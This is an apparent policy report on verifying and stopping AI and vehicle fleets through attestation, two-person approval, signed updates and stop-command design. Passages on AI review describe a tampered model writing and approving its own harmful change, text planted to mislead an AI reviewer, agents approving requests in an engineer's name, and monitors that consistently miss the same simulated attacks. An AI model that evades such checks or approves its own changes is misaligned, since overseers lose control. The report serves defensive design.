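Suppose an operator replaces a faulty model on 10,000 servers and then asks each one for a quote. It finds that 9,960 have the new weights, 25 still have the old ones and 15 don't answer. The operator can stop sending requests to those 40 servers while staff investigate. This count is complete only if the operator knows which servers it has, so a reliable hardware list like Apple's is as important as the quotes.

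A stop is harder to confirm because a machine that has lost power can't send a quote. Silence might mean that the model has stopped, that the network has failed, or that someone has disconnected the machine and left the model running. A better approach is to restart the machine into a small program that contains no model but can still send quotes. A new quote then shows that the machine is no longer running its old software. The operator should request another quote from time to time, since someone could restart the model later.

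The operator can also send ordinary requests and check that the service refuses them. This would catch a forgotten server that still handles customers' traffic, but not one that someone else is using privately.

No set of attestation quotes can rule out a copy on a machine that the operator doesn't know about. The operator can reduce this risk by storing the weights in encrypted form and giving the decryption key only to machines that attest to running approved software. During a stop, the operator withholds the key from every machine, so one that has restarted can't load the model again. This doesn't affect a machine that already has the decrypted weights in memory, or a thief who copied them earlier.

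Attestation could also help when the developer doesn't control the machines. If a customer such as the Pentagon shared its quotes, Anthropic could confirm that a dangerous version of Claude was no longer running on the listed machines, without gaining any power to switch them off. The customer would have to reveal how many machines it has and what they run, which a military user might refuse to do.

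## Does requiring two people prevent misuse?

Signatures, provenance and attestation all ultimately rely on an authorized person, who may be dishonest or mistaken, or whose account a thief may be using. Two-person integrity is a rule that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. The US armed forces wrote detailed versions of it for nuclear weapons and secret keys. Software companies have since built it into the systems that release code, manage devices and store AI models.

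### Nuclear weapons and secret keys

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units that handle nuclear weapons set up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed a reliability programme and completed safety training, and each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong step promptly. If one takes a wrong step, the other must immediately act to stop it and then report it, so even a junior member is required to object.

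The Air Force requires a team to report a violation whenever someone alone in a zone that requires two people had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. An AI developer could similarly treat it as an incident whenever a single account can replace a model's weights on its own, even if no one has misused it. The Air Force also restricts who can form a pair. Two people who both have only interim certification can't work as a pair, and a guard who controls the entrance can't pair with someone working inside.

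The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) lets staff depart from safety rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

The rule for secret communications keys relies more on locks. *Two-Person Integrity* describes containers with two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations. Two authorised people must also be present the whole time anyone handles the keys. Either can refuse access by not opening a lock. The Navy adopted two-person control of keys after John Walker, one of its warrant officers, sold keys to the Soviet Union, according to *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013). The U.S. Air Force applies the rule to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them.

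### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the NSA's systems. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators at the time. Its director, Keith Alexander, responded with a "two-man rule", under which an administrator could access or move key information only if another administrator was present. He also had server rooms locked so that only a team of two could enter. Schneier called the measure effective but expensive, and Alexander said it would take time to introduce it at some 15,000 sites.

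Three years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found the work unfinished. Auditors visited four sites and found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of them. Two people could have entered a room together, as the rule required, and then worked on different racks out of each other's sight. The NSA had told Congress in 2015 that 34 of its 40 security improvements were complete, but the auditors rated two-person access only partly implemented. The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access. A reduction would have left it with fewer people to pair up and watch.

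The public accounts give much less detail about the second administrator's duties than the Air Force's instruction does. A commenter on Schneier's post predicted that one administrator would do the work while the other played with a phone. Administrators also work together for hours at a time, often on faults that have no written procedure, so a harmful command is harder to recognise than a wrong step in a fixed routine.

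### Two people in software

Software can block an action until a second person approves it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company does this for programs in its data centres. Most of Google's code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author, and a system's owners must approve any change to that system. Google's build servers then produce the program and sign a record of where it came from. When someone tries to run the program, Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines, checks it against the rules for that service. Borg issues the credentials the program needs to reach other services only after this check.

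The check applies even to staff authorised to deploy the program, and it covers settings as well as code. Changing a service's rules is also a code change, so one engineer can't quietly relax them. A check like this could have stopped the employee who changed Grok's prompt without review.

Google lists several exceptions. Third-party code doesn't always get the same review, and services without sensitive data can have looser rules. Some machine-learning code changes so often during development that Google finds human review before deployment impractical, so it uses other controls, which it doesn't describe. An AI developer that copied Google's system would need to decide whether its most important work falls under the machine-learning exception.

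Administrators also act directly on live systems, for example by restarting a server or deleting data. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure systems, recommends multi-party authorisation for risky actions like these. The approver should see a narrow request, such as installing one particular file on ten named servers. Approving an hour of unrestricted access gives much less protection, because the approver can't know what the administrator will do with it.

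They also warn companies to "make sure the technology and social dynamics allow someone to say no". An engineer may not feel able to reject a request from a manager, or from a colleague standing next to them. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having an independent person audit some of the approvals.

### Multi Admin Approval

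After the Stryker attack, CISA recommended Multi Admin Approval, a feature of Microsoft's Intune that requires a second administrator's consent. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, an administrator who wants to wipe a laptop submits a request with a written reason, and someone from a designated group of approvers accepts or rejects it. If the request is accepted, the first administrator must then select "Complete" before the wipe goes ahead. Nobody can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator, who has the most powerful kind of account.

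A company has to turn this on separately for each type of action, such as wiping devices, running scripts or changing administrators' roles. Microsoft (2026) advises starting with device wipes and role changes.

If Stryker had required approval for wipes, the attackers would have needed a second account or a careless approver. But Intune only checks for a second account and doesn't verify that a second person is using it. An intruder who controls a Global Administrator account, as Stryker's attackers did, might be able to provide the second account too. Recast Software's guide to the feature recommends keeping approvers in a role-assignable group, whose membership fewer administrators can change. That would stop many intruders, but probably not one who controls a Global Administrator account.

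The feature sends no notifications, so approvers have to check for new requests or wait for a colleague to contact them. A request expires after three days if nobody acts on it. In an urgent case the requester will probably send a message asking for quick approval, but a thief using the requester's account could do the same. An approver should therefore call the requester on a known number before agreeing to anything destructive.

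### Security levels for model weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights against theft. According to the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a system at level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 should withstand cybercrime syndicates or insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

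A second approver is especially useful at SL3, where the defender has to consider threats from its own staff. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires two people to authorise critical operations on the models it covers. Two approvers offer little protection if a foreign intelligence service has recruited both, so vetting matters too. The standard sorts staff into five tiers, with stricter background checks for those with more access and interviews for the top two tiers and their references. According to the standard, companies may need a government's help to vet people well enough for SL5.

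Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls, which are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It also mentions stricter procedures for managing changes, but doesn't say whether these require a second approver. RAND's list of controls for deployed weights doesn't include a second approver either. Requiring two people to copy weights out of storage makes theft harder, but one person might still be able to put different weights into service, so access and change need separate rules.

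### The arithmetic of several keys

Suppose a change needs approval from at least *k* of *n* key holders, and an attacker has probability *p* of compromising each one, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker compromises exactly *i* holders is C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. The attacker's chance of success is the sum of these probabilities for every *i* from *k* to *n*.

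With *p* = 5% and a two-out-of-three rule, the attacker succeeds by compromising exactly two holders (probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125) or all three (0.05³ = 0.000125). The total probability is 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

The same method gives the chance that honest staff can't get enough approvals. The table assumes that each holder is unreachable 10% of the time. The table's last column adds one administrator who can reset every holder's login. An attacker also has a 5% chance of compromising this administrator.

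| Approvals needed | Attacker succeeds | Honest staff can't get approval | Attacker succeeds, with a shared administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% | 5.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 5.1% |

If two key holders must both approve a change, an attack is 20 times less likely to succeed than with one holder, but a legitimate change is nearly twice as likely to get stuck. Adding a third holder and requiring approval from any two is both safer and more reliable than relying on one. Requiring any three of five is better still on both counts, though the company has to vet and equip five people.

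The 5% and 10% are only examples, and no company knows its real figures precisely. The comparison between the rows is more useful than any single number.

### What makes approvals depend on each other

The last column shows how much these results depend on the key holders being independent. If they share an administrator who can reset their logins, an attacker facing a three-of-five rule has about the same chance of success as one facing a single key without such an administrator. Adding more key holders hardly helps, because the attacker can go through the administrator instead. The company would do better to remove the administrator's power to reset those logins, or to require a second person for each reset.

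A similar problem is that approvers in large organisations all tend to use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who finds a way into one may be able to get into all of them. Barrett and colleagues identify this as a key weakness of multi-party approval. A traditional remedy is to give everyone a separate, more secure computer for sensitive work, but Google found this expensive and hard to sustain.

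Barrett and colleagues suggest having the person who makes a risky request confirm it on a specially secured phone. An attacker who has hacked only that person's workstation then can't complete the request. This doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm on both devices, so they recommend also requiring approval from a second employee.

A shared manager can undermine the two-person rule without any hacking. If both approvers report to a manager who wants a model released by Friday, both may approve it because of that pressure. Choosing one approver from a different team reduces the pressure, but that person also has to understand the change. The owner of a model's safety filter might be a good choice to approve new weights, because new weights could make the filter less effective.

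The holders' absences also tend to coincide. Five people in California are likely to be asleep at the same time, as most of Stryker's American staff were when the wiping began. An attack that disables the company's login service could also make all five unreachable. If such an outage has a 1% chance of coinciding with an urgent request, a three-of-five rule fails about 1.8% of the time instead of 0.86%.

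### Rubber stamps and emergency bypasses

An approver who sees fifty harmless requests a day may stop reading them. If approvers carefully read only one request in ten, and recognise every bad one they read, 90% of bad requests still get through. Adding a second approver could make matters worse if each assumes that the other has read the request. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can also become a formality when the company's culture doesn't support them.

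A company can measure this problem by occasionally submitting requests that approvers should reject, on a test system where they could do no harm. If approvers accept 15 out of 20, the second approval is mostly a formality. Requiring fewer approvals may then help more than asking approvers to be more careful. The nuclear rule covers a limited set of tasks, whereas requiring two people to approve every small settings change trains them to approve without checking.

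Companies also need a way to bypass the rule in emergencies. At Google, an engineer can start an unreviewed program during an outage by setting an emergency flag and giving a reason. The system then alerts the central security team and the service's owners, and keeps a copy of the code. For cases where the authorisation system itself fails, Barrett and colleagues recommend letting only a small team bypass it, only from certain physically secured rooms, and testing this emergency route regularly. Some Google teams review the previous week's emergency actions together, which helps colleagues notice anyone who takes them too often.

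But a bypass lets one person act first and explain later. That's acceptable for restoring an earlier program, but much riskier for deleting weights or replacing the keys that devices trust. The nuclear manual sensibly allows emergency departures from most rules but not from the most important one. An AI developer could likewise let one engineer restore a recently approved version in an emergency, but always require two to install new weights.

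### Administrators who can switch the rule off

A two-person rule offers little protection if one person can change its settings alone. Intune requires a second account to approve a new approval policy, and companies can also protect later changes to these policies. But Microsoft warns that protecting administrators' roles too early can cause a deadlock, in which nobody can grant the permissions that approvers need. Its remedy is to delete the policy that protects the roles, fix the permissions, and recreate the policy. Until the policy is back, one administrator can change roles alone. A company should have a second person watch the repair, and should raise an alarm whenever anyone deletes such a policy.

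Powerful accounts have sometimes been exempt from approval requirements by design. Microsoft's *Enforce policy approval settings for admins* announced that from August 2024, Global Administrators could no longer bypass the approval settings on access packages, which are bundles of permissions granted together. Until then, requiring approval for a package did not necessarily restrain the accounts most worth stealing.

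Automated tools may need an exemption as well, because a script can't wait for a person to approve its actions. Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval* describes a setting that exempts chosen tools from the rule. Anyone who steals an exempt tool's credentials can do alone whatever that tool is allowed to do. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials of this kind to publish their packages. An exempt tool should therefore have very narrow permissions and be unable to wipe devices or change roles.

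### When AI writes the change

Google's requirement for a reviewer "other than the author" is easy to apply when a person writes the code. But Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If an engineer asks Claude for a change and then approves it, the change has an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. A company that wants two people involved in every change has to count the engineer who gave the instructions as the author and ask someone else to approve it.

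Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, and that about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% or so apparently needed no human involvement of either kind. If one engineer approves such a change, that approval may be the only human judgement in the process, so it can't count as a second opinion.

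Reviewers also have far more to read. Anthropic reported in its filing that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times its 2024 level. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reviewing in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours to read the same share of the code at the same speed. Some of the new code may be simple or repetitive, but few people could keep up with all of it. The Air Force would not accept a second person who was unable to spot a wrong step.

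AI reviewers can read that much, and they don't get bored or fear a manager. They still miss things, including the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, a similar task, suggest that repeating an AI review may add little. Over ten trials, the monitoring caught eight of the 40 simulated attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The eight alone put its average success rate at 20% or higher. If its misses had been independent, each attack would have had at most an 11% chance of escaping all ten trials, and only about four would have done so. The monitoring was consistently missing the same attacks, and ten more trials would probably have missed most of them again.

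Using the same model as author and reviewer is especially risky. If someone has tampered with its weights, the model could write a harmful change and then approve it, just as one compromised administrator could supply both of the accounts Intune requires. A model from another developer would be more independent, though it may have learned from similar data and share some of the same weaknesses. The change could also include text written to mislead an AI reviewer. Like any other approver, an AI reviewer provides little protection if the requester can edit its instructions or switch it off.

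AI agents often work through an engineer's own account. An agent that can use everything on the engineer's computer might therefore be able to approve a request in the engineer's name. Google's separate phone confirmation would help, as long as the agent has no access to the phone.

For now, AI review works better as an extra check than as a replacement for one of the two people. Two people can't read all the code that Claude writes in a day, but they can examine the much smaller number of changes that install new weights, weaken a safety filter or alter the approval rules.

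## What do vehicle and robot fleets show about remote updates and stops?

Of all AI fleets, vehicles and robots have the longest record of remote changes under laws written to govern such changes. A modern car can contain more than 100 electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run parts such as the brakes, locks and battery (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*). Several companies write the software for these units, and some units lack the computing power to check more than one signature. A faulty update or a badly timed stop can injure people.

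### How Uptane divides authority

Uptane is the version of TUF for vehicles. It keeps TUF's four signing roles but spreads them over two servers, called repositories, each with its own keys.

The image repository holds the software files and signed lists of their hashes. People manage it, mostly with offline keys, and may update it only once or twice a month. Every vehicle sees the same lists. The carmaker can let suppliers sign the software for the parts they make.

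The director repository decides which of those files each vehicle should install. It runs automatically and keeps most of its keys online, because it has to sign a new set of instructions whenever a vehicle asks for one. An update then goes through these steps, as the standard from Uptane describes them:

1. One unit in the car, the primary, collects signed reports from the others, the secondaries, about the software they are running. It sends these reports to the director.
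2. The director compares them with its inventory of the car's units, chooses files that work together, and signs a list that assigns each file to a particular unit.
3. The primary downloads the signed lists from both repositories and checks their signatures, version numbers and expiry dates. It accepts a file only if both lists give the same name, length and hashes.
4. The primary passes the files to the secondaries. Each secondary makes its own checks before installing anything, and reports the result.

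An attacker who takes over the director and its online keys can tell a car to install any approved file. The primary will reject the attacker's own harmful files, though, because they aren't on the image repository's list. If the attacker instead steals the image repository's keys, they can approve a harmful file, but no car will install it unless the director also lists it.

| What the attacker controls | Units that check both lists | Units that check only the director's list |
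|---|---|---|
| Image repository and its keys | Can block updates | Can block updates |
| Director and its online keys | Can block updates or choose a bad combination of approved files | Can install a harmful file, with access to the car's internal network |
| Both | Can install a harmful file | Can install a harmful file |

The last column covers secondaries that are too weak for the full check. Uptane lets them check only the director's list, which it calls partial verification. The primary normally screens out harmful files for them, so the attacker also has to get past it. With partial verification, these units also have no secure way of their own to replace a stolen key. The computer that runs a robotaxi's driving model has more than enough power for the full check, but the small controllers that carry out its decisions may not.

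The image repository's lists can also include the type of hardware each file suits and a release counter that rises when an old version becomes unsafe. With these, an attacker who controls only the director can't send door-lock software to the brakes or bring back a version with a known weakness. The counter also slows legitimate rollbacks, because staff have to fetch the offline keys to give the old file a higher counter.

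For the most important keys, Uptane's deployment guide suggests requiring five of eight signatures on the root file and three of four on the image repository's main list. It says extra keys have no benefit for the director's online roles, since an intruder on that server could use them all. If someone steals the director's online keys, the guide recommends replacing them and calling every vehicle in to a dealership. The carmaker can replace the keys over the air for units that make the full check, but it still needs to inspect the vehicles. The guide also advises against setting a car's clock by GPS, because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

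Researchers have tested Uptane's design with software that searches for every possible attack on a mathematical model of it. Hagen and colleagues report that Lorch and others found all five known weaknesses this way in 2024, along with six new ones that Uptane's standards body acknowledged. Another team showed that an attacker could hide updates from a car whose maker had left out the expiry checks. A customer would therefore need to know which checks a carmaker's cars actually make, as well as whether the company uses Uptane.

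Uptane says several major carmakers have adopted the system, but names few of them because the industry is secretive. Like TUF, the system doesn't cover malicious code added before the software is signed.

### What regulators require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes technical rules that many countries apply when deciding whether a new type of vehicle can be sold. Two of them cover remote changes. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) deals with cybersecurity, and *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) deals with software updates.

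Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which lasts at most three years. For each type of vehicle it must also assess the risks, protect against them and test the protections. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle. The manufacturer has to consider a long list of threats, including:

- forged updates and stolen signing keys
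- software that someone altered before an otherwise sound update process began
- attacks that block an urgent update
- employees who misuse their access to the servers that communicate with vehicles
- misuse of remote functions such as immobilisers.

This list covers most of the ways update channels have failed at software companies. But the regulation lets each manufacturer choose protections in proportion to the risk, so two approved cars may differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

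After the sale, the manufacturer must still monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. Its management system must cover each type of vehicle until none are left in use. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. AI developers, by contrast, usually retire a model on a date they choose, even if customers still have copies.

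Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to keep a record of each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the conditions for installing it, whether it passed its tests, and whether it affects anything an authority has already approved.

A version identifier called an RXSWIN connects the software to that approval. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The identifier starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's number for that version of the steering software. If the car doesn't store the identifiers, the manufacturer has to declare its software versions to the authority, and an inspector must be able to read them through the car's diagnostic port. Inspectors have no comparable way to check which approved weights a chatbot's server is running.

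For updates sent over the air, the manufacturer must tell the user the update's purpose, how long it should take and any functions that will be unavailable. If installing an update during a journey could be unsafe, the car must not be drivable until the installation finishes. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, also lists a requirement that a car be able to return to its previous software when an update fails. A similar rule would have helped CrowdStrike's customers. A summary by Intecs Solutions (2021) adds that the car may start an update only if it has enough power.

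*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest industry standard to Regulation 156. The standard covers the engineering of software updates for road vehicles. A manufacturer can use it to organise the work but still needs the agency's approval.

Both regulations focus on proof that the manufacturer controls its update channel. They do much less for an owner who distrusts the manufacturer. The United States has adopted neither, so they don't govern Waymo's robotaxis there.

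### Why a moving machine can't simply switch off

A vehicle or robot may be carrying someone, blocking a road or balancing on a staircase when it has to stop, so the safe state differs between machines.

| Machine | If it suddenly loses power | A safer response to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled delivery robot | Usually stays upright, perhaps on a crossing | Move clear of the crossing and stop |
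| Four-legged robot | May fall | Reach level ground and lie down |
| Drone | Falls | Land in a clear place |
| Robotaxi | May block traffic | Pull over out of the traffic lane |

Four-legged robots show the problem well because they have to keep adjusting their balance, 100 to 1,000 times a second according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of research on remotely controlled robots. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres has when it lands. Even with nobody nearby, a sudden stop on a staircase could wreck the robot.

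Sabouri also warns that a 50-millisecond connection delay could make a robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. But delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds are acceptable for ordinary handheld control, according to the same survey. The danger probably depends on how much the robot relies on the remote operator to move, since a robot that keeps its own balance can lose contact partway up a staircase and still finish the climb.

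The machine therefore needs to be able to reach its safe state without the network. It also needs enough working software and battery power to get there, so a stop command shouldn't cut off the parts that steer, brake or balance. If those parts are faulty or under an attacker's control, the machine needs a separate emergency brake or power cut-off, even though using it may cause damage.

### The San Francisco power failure

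Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but can request advice from a remote worker. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived around the same time that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

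At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had started the power failure, according to the San Francisco transportation authority (SFCTA) in its account of a later city hearing. Waymo apologised at the hearing. It said the surge had also slowed its answers on the phone line for emergency crews, so the crews had trouble getting help when they needed cars moved.

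Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car, so they can answer 20 cars a minute. If 30 cars a minute request help, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. On an ordinary day with ten requests a minute, the same workers would be idle half the time.

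Staffing levels like these assume that cars need help at different times. A power failure breaks that assumption for the whole fleet at once, much as a shared administrator undermines a rule that requires several key holders. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately could answer them in the wrong order.

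A Waymo spokesperson told Fortune that most passengers finished their trips before the cars returned to depots or pulled over. This was a sensible way to take a fleet off the road, though it failed for some cars. Three days after the power failure, the company announced a fleet-wide software update to help cars handle such events better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the cars send fewer requests for help with dark traffic signals, the same staff can handle a larger failure. But the update may not help with the next unfamiliar problem that makes hundreds of cars send requests at once.

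Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of frozen robotaxis in the way. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to control how companies use remote assistance. A useful rule would require each company to show how many cars its staff can help at once and what the cars do when nobody answers.

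An order to stop a whole robotaxi fleet could cause similar trouble. Every car would look for somewhere to pull over at once, and those that found nowhere would need help. Unless it is dangerous for the cars to keep moving, an operator could first get them off main roads and hospital routes.

### The bus operator that tested its supplier

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined what the makers of two electric buses could do to them remotely. It examined the buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could interfere. They were a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL.

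The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could, and its battery and power controls were reachable through the mobile network. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but the test found no evidence that it had ever done so. The test also found that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, which removed one of Ruter's original concerns.

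Electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied anyone could remotely manipulate its buses' steering, brakes or acceleration. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company also said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle.

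Yutong's denial of remote driving doesn't address Ruter's main point, because a manufacturer can stop a bus by cutting its power without touching the steering. The two sides do disagree about whether the update channel reaches anything important. Ruter's finding deserves more weight here because Ruter examined an actual bus, though it has published only a short summary. Yutong's promise to ask for approval is valuable, but it doesn't limit what an employee or intruder who ignored it could do with the company's access.

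Ruter's remedy doesn't depend on settling the argument. All outside communication with the bus's critical systems passes through a single connection, which Ruter can cut off. It is also building a firewall and a way to hold back incoming signals, so its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. These checks delay urgent repairs, as the Pentagon's tests of new Claude models do. Ruter would also need staff who can recognise a harmful update.

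Ruter's experts warned that this kind of isolation will get harder. They compared the buses' present functions to those of a 2016 car, with few links between systems. A self-driving bus would depend on many more connections. Nordisk Bil reports that Movia, a Danish operator with the same type of bus, began reviewing its own risk assessments after the test.

The experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. They reported the flaws to the provider, which has since fixed them. An attacker might have used such a platform to reach several manufacturers' vehicles, whatever the manufacturers intended.

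### Robots that stay connected to their makers

Buyers of smaller robots have had less chance to inspect them. In 2025 researchers disclosed that robots from the Chinese company Unitree kept a permanent connection to the manufacturer's servers through a service called CloudSail. Sabouri describes this as potential backdoor access that the robots' operators didn't know about. A permanent connection can have a legitimate use, such as remote repair, but owners can't decide whether to block one they don't know about.

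Another flaw in the robots' Bluetooth connection could have allowed an attack to spread from one robot to others nearby. Sabouri also reports that Unitree robots have had weaknesses in login secrets shared across the fleet, whereas Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots its own keys. When robots share secrets, an attacker who takes one apart may learn how to get into all of them. Unitree said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes for problems users had reported and would send them out soon. A fix protects only the robots that receive it, and a robot whose owner has sensibly kept it offline may have to wait.

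The same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor readings and information about its condition to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. This was a data leak, but it doesn't prove that anyone was controlling the robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), another assessment of the G1, found two layers of encryption and a carefully organised system of internal programs, but also critical weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

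Ruter could put a firewall in front of its buses because it had engineers, a test site and enough buying power to set conditions. A family or small business with one robot has none of these, and if it blocks the robot's connection, it may also lose security updates. Regulation 155 covers road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a household humanoid robot. A manufacturer could help these owners by listing every remote connection the robot makes and letting them refuse data collection while still receiving signed updates.

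## How can a stop command be hard to forge and still sure to arrive?

An operator can make a stop command harder to forge by requiring a second approver, a fresh signature or a phone call to confirm it. But each check can also delay or block a real command, for instance when the second approver is asleep.

Operators can compare designs by their expected loss over a year:

expected loss = P(false stop) × cost of a false stop + P(missed stop) × cost of a missed stop

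A false stop occurs when a forged order, a misused account or a mistake halts a system that should have kept running. A missed stop is a necessary order that fails or arrives too late.

Suppose a quick design lets a single employee stop a system, while a checked design requires two employees and a phone call. The quick design has a 5% chance of a false stop in a year and a 0.2% chance of a missed stop. The checked design cuts the chance of a false stop to 0.5% but raises the chance of a missed stop to 1%. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

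| System | Cost of a false stop | Cost of a missed stop | Expected loss, quick design | Expected loss, checked design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Hospital system that flags urgent scans | 50 | 20 | 2.54 | 0.45 |
| Robotaxis that halt where they are | 50 | 500 | 3.50 | 5.25 |
| Robotaxis that pull over first | 5 | 500 | 1.25 | 5.03 |

The quick design is better for the chatbot because users can easily do without it for an hour. The checked design is better for the hospital because a sudden stop could delay urgent care, and doctors reviewing the scans would catch some of a faulty system's errors. With these probabilities, the extra checks are worthwhile only if a false stop does more than about 18% as much harm as a missed one.

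For the robotaxis, the quick design is better in both cases, and pulling over first cuts that design's expected loss by about 64%, from 3.50 to 1.25. A false alarm does little harm if the cars reach a safe state before they halt, so the operator can risk stopping them quickly.

The harm from a mistaken stop also depends on how much the command stops. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can automatically stop a single conversation, but that "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity". According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the user can review the findings and sometimes let the conversation continue. A mistake there may delay one person by a few minutes. Stopping the same model for every customer could also take down the hospital's system.

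### Nuclear weapons and the "always/never" problem

Nuclear weapon designers have faced this conflict since the 1950s, because a weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use and never otherwise.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe, where a few American guards might not have been able to stop someone from seizing one. The locks, called permissive action links, block a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Some later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The troops who hold the weapon don't have the code until higher command releases it.

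Commanders worried that the code might not reach them in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people responsible for making sure the missiles could launch when ordered quietly disabled a protection against unauthorized launches. An AI company's engineers could be tempted to bypass a safeguard in the same way, for example by leaving the second approver's key in a shared drawer.

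The US Navy did without such locks on its submarine missiles for decades, partly because a submerged submarine can lose contact with its commanders. In the 1990s it added a control that requires a code from outside the submarine.

The military also sends launch orders by several routes, including satellites, aircraft and low-frequency radio. Extra routes make an order more likely to arrive without making it easier to forge, because the recipients authenticate it whichever way it comes. If three independent routes each fail 5% of the time, all three will fail at once in about one of every 8,000 attempts. An AI operator could likewise send a signed stop command over the internet, a mobile network and a data centre's separate management network, though this helps much less if one power cut can disable all three.

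Unlike a weapon, which stays idle until ordered to act, an AI system usually keeps running when it receives no order. Extra routes for the stop command therefore can't solve the whole problem for AI, since someone may deliberately cut a machine off from all of them.

### Industrial safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. A typical system has a sensor, a controller and a device that acts, such as a valve. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

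Engineers rate these systems by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that they don't work when needed. The standard divides them into four safety integrity levels:

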